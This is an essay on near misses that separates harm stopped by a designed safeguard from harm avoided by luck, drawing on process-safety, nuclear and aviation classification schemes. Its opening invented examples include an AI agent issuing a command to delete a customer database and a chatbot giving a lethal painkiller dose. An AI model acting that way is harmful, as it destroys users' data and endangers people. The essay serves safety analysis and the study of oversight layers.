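# Harm averted by a working safeguard versus harm averted by luck

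## Two ways a dangerous event can end without harm

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Chemical plants, airlines and hospitals record near misses because the same causes may lead to an accident later. Some near misses end without harm because a safeguard worked, such as a valve that closed or a pharmacist who queried a prescription. Others end without harm by chance, after every safeguard failed or where none was installed. If an incident log has only one column for harm, both kinds are recorded there as "none".

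Three invented events with AI systems, none of which harms anyone, show the difference. In the first, someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The chatbot writes an answer, but a classifier, a second model that sorts text into allowed and blocked, stops it before it reaches the screen. In the second, a company has set an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) to free up disk space, and the agent generates a command that would delete the customer database. The company's software holds every deletion until an engineer approves it, and the engineer on duty reads this one and refuses. In the third, a man with back pain asks a chatbot how many painkillers he can take in a day, and the chatbot's answer is a lethal dose. He loses interest and has a hot bath instead.

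### Safeguards, challenges and near misses

A safeguard, which engineers also call a barrier, is anything designed to stop a dangerous event from leading to harm, such as a device, a rule, a piece of software or a person assigned to check. Sklet's *Safety barriers* (2006) found no shared definition in the industrial literature and proposed that a barrier is any means, physical or not, that is "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate" accidents and other unwanted events. For Sklet, "planned" implies that reducing risk is at least one of the barrier's purposes. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, defines a safeguard more loosely, as any device, system or action that interrupts the chain of events. The hot bath was a safeguard under the glossary's definition but not under Sklet's. Sklet's definition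 is more useful for judging how far to rely on a safeguard, because nobody can maintain or test a stranger's loss of interest.

Sklet also distinguishes barriers from the factors that affect how well they work, such as the competence of an outside checker or the testing of gas detectors. So the approval step is the barrier that stopped the delete command, and the engineer's training and tiredness are factors that affect it.

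A challenge, or demand, is an occasion that calls for a safeguard, whether or not the safeguard works. The nerve-agent answer was a challenge to the classifier, and the delete command was a challenge to the approval step. The painkiller answer was a challenge to whatever checks the chatbot's maker had installed, all of which failed. The last safeguard is the one after which only chance can prevent harm. If the company with the database keeps no backups, the engineer's approval is the last safeguard; otherwise, the backups are.

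"Near miss" is a harder term, because fields differ on whether a working safeguard's catch counts as one. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) has glossary entries that support both readings. One defines a near miss as an event in which an accident could plausibly have resulted "if circumstances had been slightly different". This fits the painkiller answer well and the blocked nerve-agent answer badly, since a good classifier would have blocked the latter in slightly different circumstances too. Another entry, *Near-Miss Incident*, includes unsafe conditions that activated one or more layers of protection, which describes the blocked answer exactly. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, includes both kinds of event. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) summarizes its definition as anything that threatened data or services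 and then either "was prevented or did not materialize". In *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) consulted health professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries and found no clear agreement. The disagreement over AI is more basic, because regulations and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident at all, and on whether there must be actual harm, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

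An intercepted event is a dangerous event that a safeguard stopped. A luck-averted event is a dangerous event that caused no harm even though it got past every safeguard or there was no safeguard to stop it.

### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of how safeguards fit together comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), he reviewed disasters including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argued that none had a single cause. He drew an organization as a row of planes, one behind the other, with senior decision makers at the back and the system's defenses at the front. Several causes had to combine to open a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defenses. In a well-protected system, he wrote, the chance that one isolated act would get through them all was "vanishingly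 small".

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing behind the Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the cheese in the early 1990s. The best-known version is one that Reason simplified for doctors a decade after the first.

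In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares each layer of defense, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown, a surgeon or a procedure, to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no damage, because the next slice is solid at that spot. Harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard reach a victim. Some holes are active failures, meaning slips, mistakes and broken rules by people in direct contact with the system, and these are usually short-lived. Others are latent conditions, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a night shift with too few people, which result from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years. A harmless event therefore deserves attention, since the hole that let it through may still be there the next day.

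In the nerve-agent case, the first slice was the chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. The request got through a hole in that slice, and the classifier stopped it. The delete command got past whatever training the agent had against destructive actions, and the approval step stopped it. The painkiller answer got through every slice and harmed nobody. The drawing can't show an event like this, where luck averted the harm, because its arrow always ends at "Losses" once it passes through the last slice.

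Larouzee and Le Coze sort the many criticisms of the model, one of which is that it is linear. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, classed it as "complex linear", meaning that causes from different levels of an organization add up along a line, whereas in newer models they feed back on one another. Nancy Leveson of MIT went further and called it the old domino theory of accidents with slices in place of dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, has a good answer to this comparison. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the last, but in Reason's model each failure is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. When one barrier fails, the assumption is that the next will normally hold. An intercepted event is a case of one barrier failing and the next holding, which a row of dominoes cannot represent.

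Leveson's other charge, that the model assumes the barriers are independent, is harder to dismiss. Hopkins grants that real barriers often are not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail, though he does not count this against the model. It could matter a good deal for AI systems. If a company builds its classifier by retraining the model that runs its chatbot, a disguised request that gets past the chatbot may get past the classifier for the same reason, so that two slices have a hole in the same place. The cheese drawing does not require barriers to be independent, but Sklet notes that the chemical engineers' center and the international standard IEC 61508 both include independence in their definitions of a protection layer.

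The Swiss cheese model also doesn't measure how wide the holes are. Larouzee and Le Coze report the objection that it lacks tools for translating slices and holes into the particulars of a real plant or ward, and they quote Reason's admission that no crucial experiment could ever refute it. People disagree on how to read it. In Thomas Perneger's 2005 survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only half understood the arrow as a path toward an accident, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to make the system safer. The model is useful for marking where an event stopped, but estimating how often the same slice would stop the next one requires counting how often it was challenged and how often it failed.

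### Cases on the border

The three AI events are clear because they were made up to be clear. Real ones often fall somewhere between a safeguard and luck.

If the delete command had no approval step, a colleague might still happen to walk past, see it on the screen and stop it. A competent person would have saved the database, as before, but nobody had given this person the job of checking. Something similar happened in 2016, when thieves used false payment messages to try to steal nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. According to van Steen and colleagues, a Deutsche Bank employee questioned a message that misspelled "foundation" as "fandation", which prevented a further loss of around $850 million to $870 million. They class the episode as deliberate human intervention, which is fair to the employee, but the catch also depended on the thieves' spelling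 mistake.

An opinion piece published by Apolitical describes a British High Court extradition case of July 2026 in which the prosecution's formal submissions cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The Crown Prosecution Service said that generative AI may have been the immediate source and that the operative cause was inadequate checking. The false citations passed from one document to another, survived an early stage of the proceedings, and came to light before the main hearing. The writer asks whether a designed control will catch the next such error, or only a person who happens to doubt it. It is hard to say whether a safeguard or luck averted the harm here, because no earlier stage was set up to catch invented citations, yet a court is in part a checking procedure, with a judge and opposing lawyers who have reason to look things up.

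An event can also stop as a side effect of something else. For example, the delete command might fail because a technician took the database server offline that morning to replace a disk. Van Steen and colleagues describe how a cyberattack can stall because its target system is down with an unrelated fault, or because the victim has not yet installed the software update that the attacker's code was written for. They warn that relying on such outcomes may "create a false sense of security".

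Their own scheme sorts near misses by whether a human or a system prevented the harm, and whether by acting or by not acting. It does not quite separate safeguards from luck. Its human inaction category includes both an employee who believes a fraudulent email but gets busy and forgets to answer it, and an employee who refuses, under pressure, to skip the second signature that a payment requires. Forgetting the email was luck, but the second signature was a working safeguard written into the payment rules.

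The most awkward case is a safeguard that works only by luck. Suppose the classifier scores each answer from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. The nerve-agent answer scored 0.97. A week later the chatbot writes a similar answer for another user, and it scores 0.81 only because it happens to contain the usual name of a compound. With a description in place of the name, it would have scored 0.60 and gone through. The classifier blocked both answers, and the log records them as identical successes.

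### A test for telling safeguard from luck

We can usually tell a working safeguard from luck by asking whether the thing that stopped the event was designed to stop events of that kind, and whether it would probably do so again.

| What stopped the event | Designed for it? | Would probably do so again? | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, score 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Intercepted |
| Engineer at the approval step | Yes | Yes, if the engineer really reads each command | Intercepted |
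| Classifier, score 0.81 | Yes | Doubtful | Intercepted, but weak evidence for the classifier |
| Colleague walking past | No | No | Luck-averted |
| Server offline for a new disk | No | No | Luck-averted |
| Man has a bath instead | No | No | Luck-averted |

The question about design corresponds to Sklet's term "planned", and someone who knows the system can usually answer it on the day of the event. The question about repetition is harder. Chemical engineers apply a strict version of it to independent protection layers. Under AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, such a layer must be able to stop the scenario without being affected by whatever started it or by any other layer. Its owners must also design and manage it to meet seven attributes, including reliability and regular validation, maintenance and auditing. One successful catch is far from enough to show that a layer meets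 that standard. A classifier that misses half of what it should block will still catch the next dangerous answer half the time, and when it does, its log looks the same as the log of a classifier that misses one in a thousand.

For the same reason, the doubtful catch at 0.81 has to stay in the count as a success, with its score recorded next to the result. Discarding the lucky successes while keeping all the failures would make the classifier look worse than it is. The case of the colleague who walked past is different because the company can replace the luck with a safeguard by making a second reader part of the procedure.

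A hospital, an airline or an AI company can record intercepted and luck-averted events together and still mark which kind each one was. There are reasons to keep them together. Both begin with the same sort of dangerous event, and the person filling in the form may not know what stopped it. Van Steen and colleagues add that leaving out the passive cases would tilt learning toward whatever people visibly did. Some schemes do mark the difference. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* describes one that has separate entries for "no harm, impact prevented" and "no harm, impact not prevented".

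The two kinds of event also differ in what they show about how reliable the safeguards are. An intercepted event is a success for the safeguard that stopped it and a failure for every safeguard it had already passed. An event averted by luck is a failure for all the safeguards in its path, just as an accident is. An engineer can therefore learn as much about the chatbot's checks from the man who had a bath instead of taking the pills as from a man who took them.

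## Chemical plants: counting how often safety systems are called on

Oil refineries and chemical plants record the occasions when a safety system had to act, including those when it worked. The main scheme for doing this came out of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board recommended afterwards that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, help create common indicators of process safety, meaning how well plants keep dangerous materials under control. Until then, according to API (2024), the industry had no standard measure, and some companies judged their process safety by their workplace injury figures. Those figures mostly reflect falls, cuts and sprains, and a refinery can have few of these while its pressure valves corrode.

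### The four tiers

The result was API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010, which sorts indicators into four tiers. The third edition came out in 2021. The fourth, published in August 2026, keeps the four tiers and updates the dollar thresholds for inflation (API, 2026).

Tier 1 covers major releases. An unplanned release of material from its equipment counts as Tier 1 if it kills someone, injures a worker badly enough to miss work, puts an outsider in hospital or leads officials to evacuate the neighborhood. It also counts if it leads to a fire or explosion that costs the company at least $100,000 (the 2021 figure), or if the quantity released within an hour exceeds a threshold that depends on how dangerous the material is. Tier 2 covers lesser releases that exceed a lower threshold, cause a less serious injury or do at least $2,500 of fire damage.

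A release can qualify for Tier 1 or 2 by quantity alone, so these tiers include events in which luck prevented the harm. A large enough cloud of flammable gas is a Tier 1 event even if it drifts away without meeting a spark and nobody is hurt. A spill can also count when a containment wall catches all of it. The companion guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), treats even a contained Tier 1 release as a sign of weakness in several protection layers.

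Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, which are events that went some way towards harm but stopped short of Tier 2. Typical indicators are demands on safety systems, small leaks, failed inspections and readings outside the safe operating limits. Tier 4 measures, whether or not any event has occurred, the routine management work that safeguards depend on, such as finishing training on schedule, keeping procedures up to date and inspecting critical equipment.

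Every spring, API collects data on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events from companies with US refineries and petrochemical plants. It calculates rates per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Companies that follow the practice must also keep Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators, but they choose their own, and API does not collect them.

### A relief valve that opens as designed

A relief valve opens by itself when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The gas it lets out often goes to a flare, which burns it. *Key Performance Indicators (KPI) for installed SIS* (Goteti, 2017), a set of slides by a Honeywell safety consultant, gives the example of a vessel that the ordinary controls hold at 3 bar. If the pressure reaches 3.75 bar, an automatic trip closes the inlet, and if it reaches 4 bar, the relief valve opens. The vessel's permitted maximum is 5 bar.

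Suppose a control valve sticks open, the pressure climbs, and the trip closes the inlet. No gas escapes, but CCPS counts a near miss because its process safety definition includes any challenge to a safety system. CCPS separates demands with "successful operation of the safety system" from demands on which one or more safety systems failed but the result stayed below Tier 2.

The table applies these rules to Goteti's vessel.

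| What happened after the control valve stuck | How CCPS would count it | What prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trip closed the inlet | Tier 3, demand met | The trip |
| Trip failed, relief valve sent gas to the flare | Tier 3, demand with a failure | The relief valve |
| Trip and relief valve both failed, and the supply happened to run out | Tier 3, demand with a failure | Luck |
| Trip failed, relief valve opened, and a large discharge rained liquid onto the site | Tier 1 or Tier 2 | The relief valve protected the vessel, but the discharge was itself a hazard |

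The two middle rows show that the CCPS categories don't quite separate harm averted by safeguards from harm averted by luck. CCPS classifies events by whether any safety system failed, so an event that the relief valve stopped falls into the same category as one that no safeguard stopped. A plant that wants to know how near it came to a rupture has to record which safeguard, if any, ended the event.

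As the last row shows, a valve can open exactly as designed and still cause a reportable release. Under the CCPS criteria, a relief discharge moves up to Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it exceeds the threshold quantity and has one of four results: liquid rains out, the discharge reaches a potentially unsafe place, people on site have to shelter or leave, or the authorities take a measure such as closing a road. Goteti classes relief discharges by quantity alone, which would move more successful valve openings into the top two tiers.

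For some devices, CCPS suggests counting every challenge, regardless of outcome. For a mechanical shutdown system, this includes every valid signal to shut down, "whether or not the device actually responds". This count is the most useful for judging reliability because it includes both successes and failures. Dividing the failures by the total gives a rough estimate of the probability of failure on demand, the share of challenges on which a safeguard fails. If a compressor's shutdown system receives 40 valid signals and responds to 39, the estimate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

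CCPS also counts faults found when nothing has gone wrong. In one of its examples, inspectors found an emergency vent line completely blocked with iron scale. In another, workers replacing a rupture disk, a thin plate that should burst at a set pressure, found the shipping cover still on it. Luckily, neither safeguard was needed while it was out of action, but a log of demands alone would not include either fault.

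### Why a success goes into the count

Every demand on the trip means that the ordinary controls failed to keep the process in its safe range, even when the trip works and closes the inlet. In the Swiss cheese model, one slice has stopped what an earlier slice let through. A manager who looks only at the trip's perfect record could leave the sticking control valve in place for years.

The demand rate also enters directly into the risk. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, a paper by a reliability specialist at ABB Consulting, gives the usual calculation for a single safety device that has to act only rarely:

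accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

Technicians can learn about the probability of failure by testing the device, but they can't learn the demand rate this way because it depends on the rest of the plant, including the age of its pumps, the quality of its raw materials and the habits of its operators.

A successful response can also serve as a test. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) work through a flare system with two safeguards. If demands on the main one rise from 2 to 10 a year, it has to be five times as reliable to keep the risk the same. With a single sensor and valve, and their hypothetical failure rates, this would take 18 tests a year instead of about 4. That much testing would wear out the equipment, so they suggest that operators combine regular tests with credit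 for successful responses to real demands.

### Comparing the demand rate with the design

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a system that acts only when called on, SIL 1 means it fails on between one in a hundred and one in ten demands, and each further level is ten times stricter. Engineers choose the level partly based on how often they expect demands.

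The standard requires the company to check that expectation later. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), a national edition with the same text as the 2003 international version, requires the risk assessment to record probable demand rates. It also requires procedures for assessing the actual rate in operation, in order to "verify the assumptions made during risk assessment". Operators also have to monitor what causes the demands. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019), an article by a safety consultant at Schneider Electric, says the 2016 edition turned such practices from recommendations into requirements. This is not quite right for the demand rate, since the 2003 clause already used the mandatory "shall".

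By King's figures, a safety device breaks on average once in 25 years (0.04 times a year), and technicians test it once a year. A hidden fault lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so the device is out of action for about 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 of the time. This fraction is its probability of failure on demand. If the designers assume one demand in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years.

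Now suppose that demands arrive every two years, five times as often as the designers assumed. The device is as reliable as before, but the accident rate is now 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 a year, or one accident in 100 years, which is five times the rate in the plant's design documents.

The operators wouldn't learn this from the device's failures, because there would probably be none. Over ten years they would see about five demands, and the device would have about a 90% chance (0.98 to the fifth power) of meeting all five. A plant that logged only failures would then have nothing on record, but one that also logged demands would have five where the design assumed one. If demands arrive independently and the assumed rate were right, five or more would occur in only about one in 270 ten-year periods, so the engineers would have good reason to redo the calculation.

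The simple multiplication slightly overstates the increase. King gives a fuller formula for a single device, where λ is the rate at which it breaks, D the demand rate and T the time between tests:

accidents per year = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

With the same figures, the risk rises about 4.5 times instead of five, because a broken device can allow only one accident before someone finds the fault and repairs it. Accidents therefore can't happen more often than the device breaks. King shows how large the error from multiplying can get with an example of 100 demands a year, where the method predicts two accidents a year from a device that breaks once in 25 years. At such rates the number of demands hardly matters, and engineers should look at how often the device breaks.

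This ceiling depends on the safeguard breaking and staying broken. It doesn't apply to a person who checks documents and overlooks one error in fifty at random. With five times as many errors, that person will miss five times as many.

A safety system can be called on far more often than its designers assumed. Grone describes a heater at a small refinery with an automatic shutdown for low fuel-gas pressure. The design team expected about one demand in 30 years, but the heater tripped on low gas five times in five years. An auditor reading the maintenance records noticed that workers had replaced the gas filter five times. Budget cuts had stretched its scheduled maintenance from every quarter to every year, and dirty gas was clogging it. Technicians had tested the shutdown system regularly throughout, and its design had not changed, but Grone calculates that the heater now needed SIL 3 protection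 and had SIL 1. He works for a company that sells safety services, and he calls a thirtyfold rise in demands "two orders of magnitude", which is generous. Still, the case illustrates well how a change to a filter's maintenance schedule can undermine a safety calculation without anyone seeing the connection.

King describes a project team that expected a drum in a flare system to need its pressure protection only rarely, like the other equipment they had assessed. Staff who had run similar plants estimated that it would need it about 22 times a year, and the mistake came to light before it did any damage.

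A very low assumed rate is also hard to check. Five years without a demand are to be expected if demands come every 30 years, but they are also unremarkable if demands come every ten. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, finds that when demands come more often than designers assumed, the accident rate can reach nearly ten times the tolerable limit, even though the device meets its specification. It recommends that designers never assume fewer than one demand in ten years. Demands on the refinery heater would still have been ten times as frequent as that minimum, but its owners would have started with a stronger safeguard.

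### Limits of the count

A Tier 3 count is useful for following one plant over time but poor for comparing companies. API and CCPS both consider Tier 3 too specific to each facility for that. A refinery with 900 relief valves will log more openings than one with 200, and one company may count every reading outside the safe operating limits while another counts only shutdowns. API's principles for a valid indicator include a consistent definition, a large enough set of data, a denominator and a stable reporting group. Tier 3 indicators don't meet the first of these when each company defines its own.

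A rising count is also ambiguous. CCPS treats a growing number of near misses as a warning of something worse, but it also says that a rise is a good sign when a company first starts a reporting program, because people are noticing and recording more. It expects that serious releases may fall while near-miss reports increase. Demands that the control system logs automatically are less ambiguous, since a trip leaves a record whether or not anyone reports it. It would help plants to keep those automatic counts separate from voluntary reports.

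Automatic logs also record false trips. A drifting pressure sensor can make the trip close the inlet while the vessel is at a normal 3 bar. The process stayed within its safe range, so this was not a demand, and counting it as one would exaggerate the danger. IEC 61511 lists the causes of demands and the causes of false trips as separate items to monitor.

US nuclear regulation makes a similar distinction. Under 10 CFR 50.73, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on event reports, power-plant operators report actuations (startups) of listed safety systems, such as emergency cooling pumps and backup diesel generators. The commission's guidance calls an actuation valid if it responds to plant conditions that require the system, or if someone starts the system on purpose outside a planned test. Other actuations, such as those caused by a faulty sensor or a technician's slip, are invalid.

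Under the rule as the commission amended it in 2000, a valid actuation required a written report within 60 days, but operators could report most invalid ones by telephone. They did not have to report an invalid actuation if the system was properly out of service at the time or had already done its job. A false signal that shut down a running reactor still required the written report.

An invalid actuation provides some evidence about reliability. If a false signal starts an emergency pump, that shows the pump can start, but not that the sensor would detect a real emergency. A list of actuations also omits the most important failures, because a system that fails to respond to a valid signal never actuates. The nuclear rule covers these failures separately, as conditions that could have kept a safety system from doing its job. Counting valid signals, as CCPS suggests for mechanical shutdowns,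 includes both responses and failures to respond in one total.

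## Aviation: scoring an event by the safeguards that were left

A simple count of demands gives a near miss the same weight whether three more safeguards remained behind the one that worked or none did. Aviation safety analysts tell these cases apart by estimating, after each event, how much protection was left. The best-known method is Event Risk Classification (ERC), which a working group of aviation safety professionals called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) developed between 2007 and 2010.

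### Two questions about a single event

The usual method at the time was to place each event on a grid of severity against likelihood. The ARMS Working Group's slides *How to Risk Assess Using the New ARMS Methodology* (2010) illustrate the problem with this method using an exercise from a training course of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. In the exercise, an Airbus A310 spilled fuel over a strip of tarmac 25 meters long while preparing to leave. The course answer was that the probability was remote, the severity was hazardous, and the risk was acceptable with mitigation.

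The group objected that a past event has no frequency. An analyst who calls the spill "remote" has to decide what is remote (another spill, a skidding vehicle, a fire, a fatal fire) and whether that rating applies to other aircraft and airports. Two analysts can easily decide differently. Grading by the actual outcome doesn't help, because a near miss in the air has no injuries or damage to grade.

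Under ERC the analyst leaves frequency out and asks two questions about the event itself:

1. If it had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible accident have been?
2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The analyst takes the aircraft, the weather and the time of day as they were, and ignores any barrier that had already failed. A quite improbable accident can still be the answer to the first question, because the analyst accounts for its improbability when answering the second.

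*Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Chakib, 2021), a presentation for ICAO's Middle East office, defines the four possible answers to the second question. "Effective" typically means that several good barriers were left. "Limited" describes an abnormal situation that is harder to manage but still has a considerable margin. "Minimal" means that some barriers were in place but together would have done little. "Not effective" means that the accident happened, or that only "pure luck or exceptional skills" prevented it.

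The two answers pick out a box in this matrix:

| Most credible accident | Effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some boxes have unusual values, such as 21 and 102, so that every box has a different number. Events in red boxes require an immediate in-depth investigation, those in yellow boxes require a closer look, and those in green boxes go into the database.

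The group chose a fire under the aircraft as the most credible accident from the fuel spill and rated it major. Ignition sources near a parked aircraft are few, the cabin would have withstood an outside fire for a while, and passengers could have left by some of the exits. The group judged these barriers limited, so the spill scored 21, in the yellow band.

In the right-hand column, an event that ended harmlessly by luck gets the same score as the crash itself. This is sensible, since every safeguard failed in both cases. Exceptional skill goes in the same column as luck, though this may seem unfair to the pilot, because an airline can't assume that the next crew will have it.

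### The same harmless outcome, scored twice

Suppose a controller mistakenly clears an airliner with 150 passengers to climb through the altitude of another. She notices on her radar screen while the two are still ten miles apart, and stops the climb. If she had missed it, an automatic conflict alert in the control room, the collision warnings in both cockpits and the pilots' view of a clear sky could all still have prevented a collision. The most credible accident would be catastrophic and the remaining barriers were effective, so the event scores 50.

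On another day the controller makes the same mistake and is too busy to notice. One aircraft's transponder, the device that reports its position, has failed, which disables both the conflict alert and the cockpit warnings. The aircraft are in cloud. They pass 200 feet apart because one left the gate late, and the event scores 2,500.

Under ERC the lucky escape counts for fifty times as much as the early catch, and Chakib describes the sum of such scores over many events as the "historic" amount of risk an operator has taken. However, if three reserve safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in a thousand. On that assumption, the early catch was a thousand times less likely to end in an accident than the lucky escape, so a ratio of fifty gives early catches too much weight in the sum. The values are useful for ranking reports, but they are not probabilities,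 and ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) notes that users may change them.

### The European scheme

In October 2020 the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034*, a more detailed version of the same idea. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes the regulation's text as *The common European risk classification scheme*.

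The analyst first gives the potential accident a letter, based on its type and the number of people it could have killed. For a collision in the air, X stands for more than 100 possible deaths, S for 20 to 100, M for 2 to 19, and I for a single death. The analyst then goes through eight barriers, listed in the order they normally come into play, and identifies the one that stopped the event.

The barrier that stopped the event is marked "Stopped". Each later barrier is "Remaining" if it still stood between the event and the accident, "Failed" if it did not work, or "Not Applicable". "Remaining" and "Failed" are each further marked "Known" or "Assumed". Barriers before the "Stopped" one score nothing, because they did not prevent the accident. The analyst adds up the weights of the "Stopped" barrier and the "Remaining" ones.

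| Barrier | Weight | Controller's early catch | Lucky pass in cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 2. Tactical planning | 2 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 3. Regulations, procedures, processes | 3 | Not counted | Not counted |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | Stopped | Failed |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | Remaining | Failed |
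| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Remaining | Failed |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | Remaining | Stopped |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | 1 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Sum of weights** | | **7** | **1** |

A second table in the regulation converts the sum into a barrier score from 0 (the accident happened) to 9. The early catch's sum of 7 gives a score of 4, making it an X4, and the lucky pass's sum of 1 gives a score of 1, making it an X1. Each rating also has a numerical value for use in totals. X4 has a value of 100 and falls in the yellow band, while X1 has a value of 100,000 and falls in the red band. The lucky pass therefore counts a thousand times as much as the early catch, compared with fifty times under ERC. An actual collision would be an X0, with a value of 1,000,000.

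Providence would not count as a barrier under Sklet's definition. Listing it still lets the analyst record that luck ended the event, but the same entry also covers "intangible barriers", so a mark there does not always mean luck.

The final score loses some of this detail. Suppose the two crews see each other at the last moment and swerve. Late recovery stopped the event and providence remained, which gives a sum of 2. Sums of 1 and 2 both convert to a barrier score of 1, so the swerve is also an X1. To count how often pilots prevented an accident and how often luck did, a reader has to go back to the barrier entries.

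An assumed barrier also scores as much as a known one. If technicians later discovered that the warning systems would not have worked on the day of the early catch, the event's sum would drop from 7 to 4 and its score would change from X4 to X2. The event would move from yellow to red and from 100 to 10,000, although nothing about the flight had changed. An analyst can easily assume that a warning system was working when nobody has checked it, but a later reader can at least use the "Assumed" label to find which barriers to check.

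### How the UK Airprox Board grades a close encounter

An airprox is a reported close encounter between aircraft. The UK Airprox Board, a joint body of the Civil Aviation Authority and the Ministry of Defence, assesses each one in Britain and publishes the result. It grades the barriers and the risk separately.

According to the UK Airprox Board's *Airprox barrier assessment*, members consider nine barriers against a mid-air collision. Since 2019 they have graded each for provision, meaning how far it was available, and application, meaning how well the people involved used it. A color shows each barrier's overall effectiveness, with green for fully effective, yellow for partially effective and red for ineffective. Since 2017 the board has also distinguished barriers that were absent from those that were present but unused. If only one aircraft carried a collision warning system, but its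 pilot acted on the warning in good time, the barrier was partially available but fully effective.

The barriers also have weights, which a group of experienced pilots and controllers set by judgment. Pilots seeing and avoiding each other counts for 5% of the total protection in controlled airspace and 20% in uncontrolled airspace, where there may be no controller to help. The board says these figures are subjective.

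For the risk itself, the board uses four international categories, A to D, and a fifth of its own. The international wording does not mention luck, but the descriptions in the UK Airprox Board's *UKAB Findings on Contributory Factors and Risk* (2019) do, in three of the five categories:

- **A, serious risk of collision.** The aircraft came as close as they could without colliding, or missed only because "providence played a major part in events". The pilots either did not know about each other or could not act in time to make much difference.
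- **B, safety not assured.** Margins fell well below normal through "chance, misjudgement or inaction", or a pilot averted a likely collision with emergency action at the last minute.
- **C, no risk of collision.** Safety was degraded, but "fortuitous circumstances" or early enough sighting, information or action let the pilots monitor the situation or keep clear.
- **D, not assessable.** The board did not have enough information, or had conflicting evidence.
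- **E, normal safety standards.** The encounter turned out to be benign.

Only category A means that chance prevented a collision. In category B, chance can help bring the aircraft close together. In category C, it can help keep them apart at an earlier stage, so a C may reflect a pilot's good lookout or luck, and only the barrier grades would show which.

| Event | ERC | European scheme | Airprox category |
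|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stops the climb at ten miles | 50 | X4 (100) | C |
| Crews swerve at the last moment | 502, or 2,500 if it took exceptional skill | X1 (100,000) | B |
| Aircraft pass in cloud by luck | 2,500 | X1 (100,000) | A |

The Airprox categories are the best of the three at separating a last-second rescue from luck. They leave out how bad the accident would have been, because under the guidelines members consider only what happened and judge "purely risk of collision, not risk from collision". A collision avoided by luck is rated A whether the aircraft were two gliders or two full airliners. An airline deciding which report to investigate first would want to know the potential severity, which ERC's first question covers.

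Under the guidelines, members also do not usually assign a contributory factor to a fully effective barrier, except for see-and-avoid. The published record therefore has more detail on why barriers failed than on why they worked.

### Objections to the method

ICAO's 2024 review is favorable overall, though it lists several limitations. It describes ERC as simple and pragmatic, and concludes that more consistent scores are worth the extra work.

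One criticism of ERC is that it rests on a linear model of accidents, a criticism also made of the Swiss cheese model. ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) illustrates this criticism with two imaginary readers of an accident report. One finds the report practical and useful. The other finds it a little too straightforward, and wonders how normal work varies from day to day and how cost pressure slowly changes what an organization accepts. ICAO answers that both approaches are valuable and that an organization can use both.

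That is a fair defense of ERC as a way to sort reports, but a weaker one of ERC as an estimate of the remaining margin. The failed transponder disabled both the conflict alert and the cockpit warnings, so an analyst who had counted these as two separate safeguards would have overstated the protection. The European scheme partly avoids this mistake by treating all warning systems as one barrier.

Another limitation is that analysts still have to judge whether an accident was possible and how strong the remaining barriers were. The ARMS group concedes this but replies that ERC fixes the circumstances and lets others see and dispute the judgments. ICAO agrees that the result is far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix, but it cites no measurement of how often two analysts give the same event the same score. The last-second swerve could score 502 or 2,500, which suggests that analysts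 would sometimes disagree widely.

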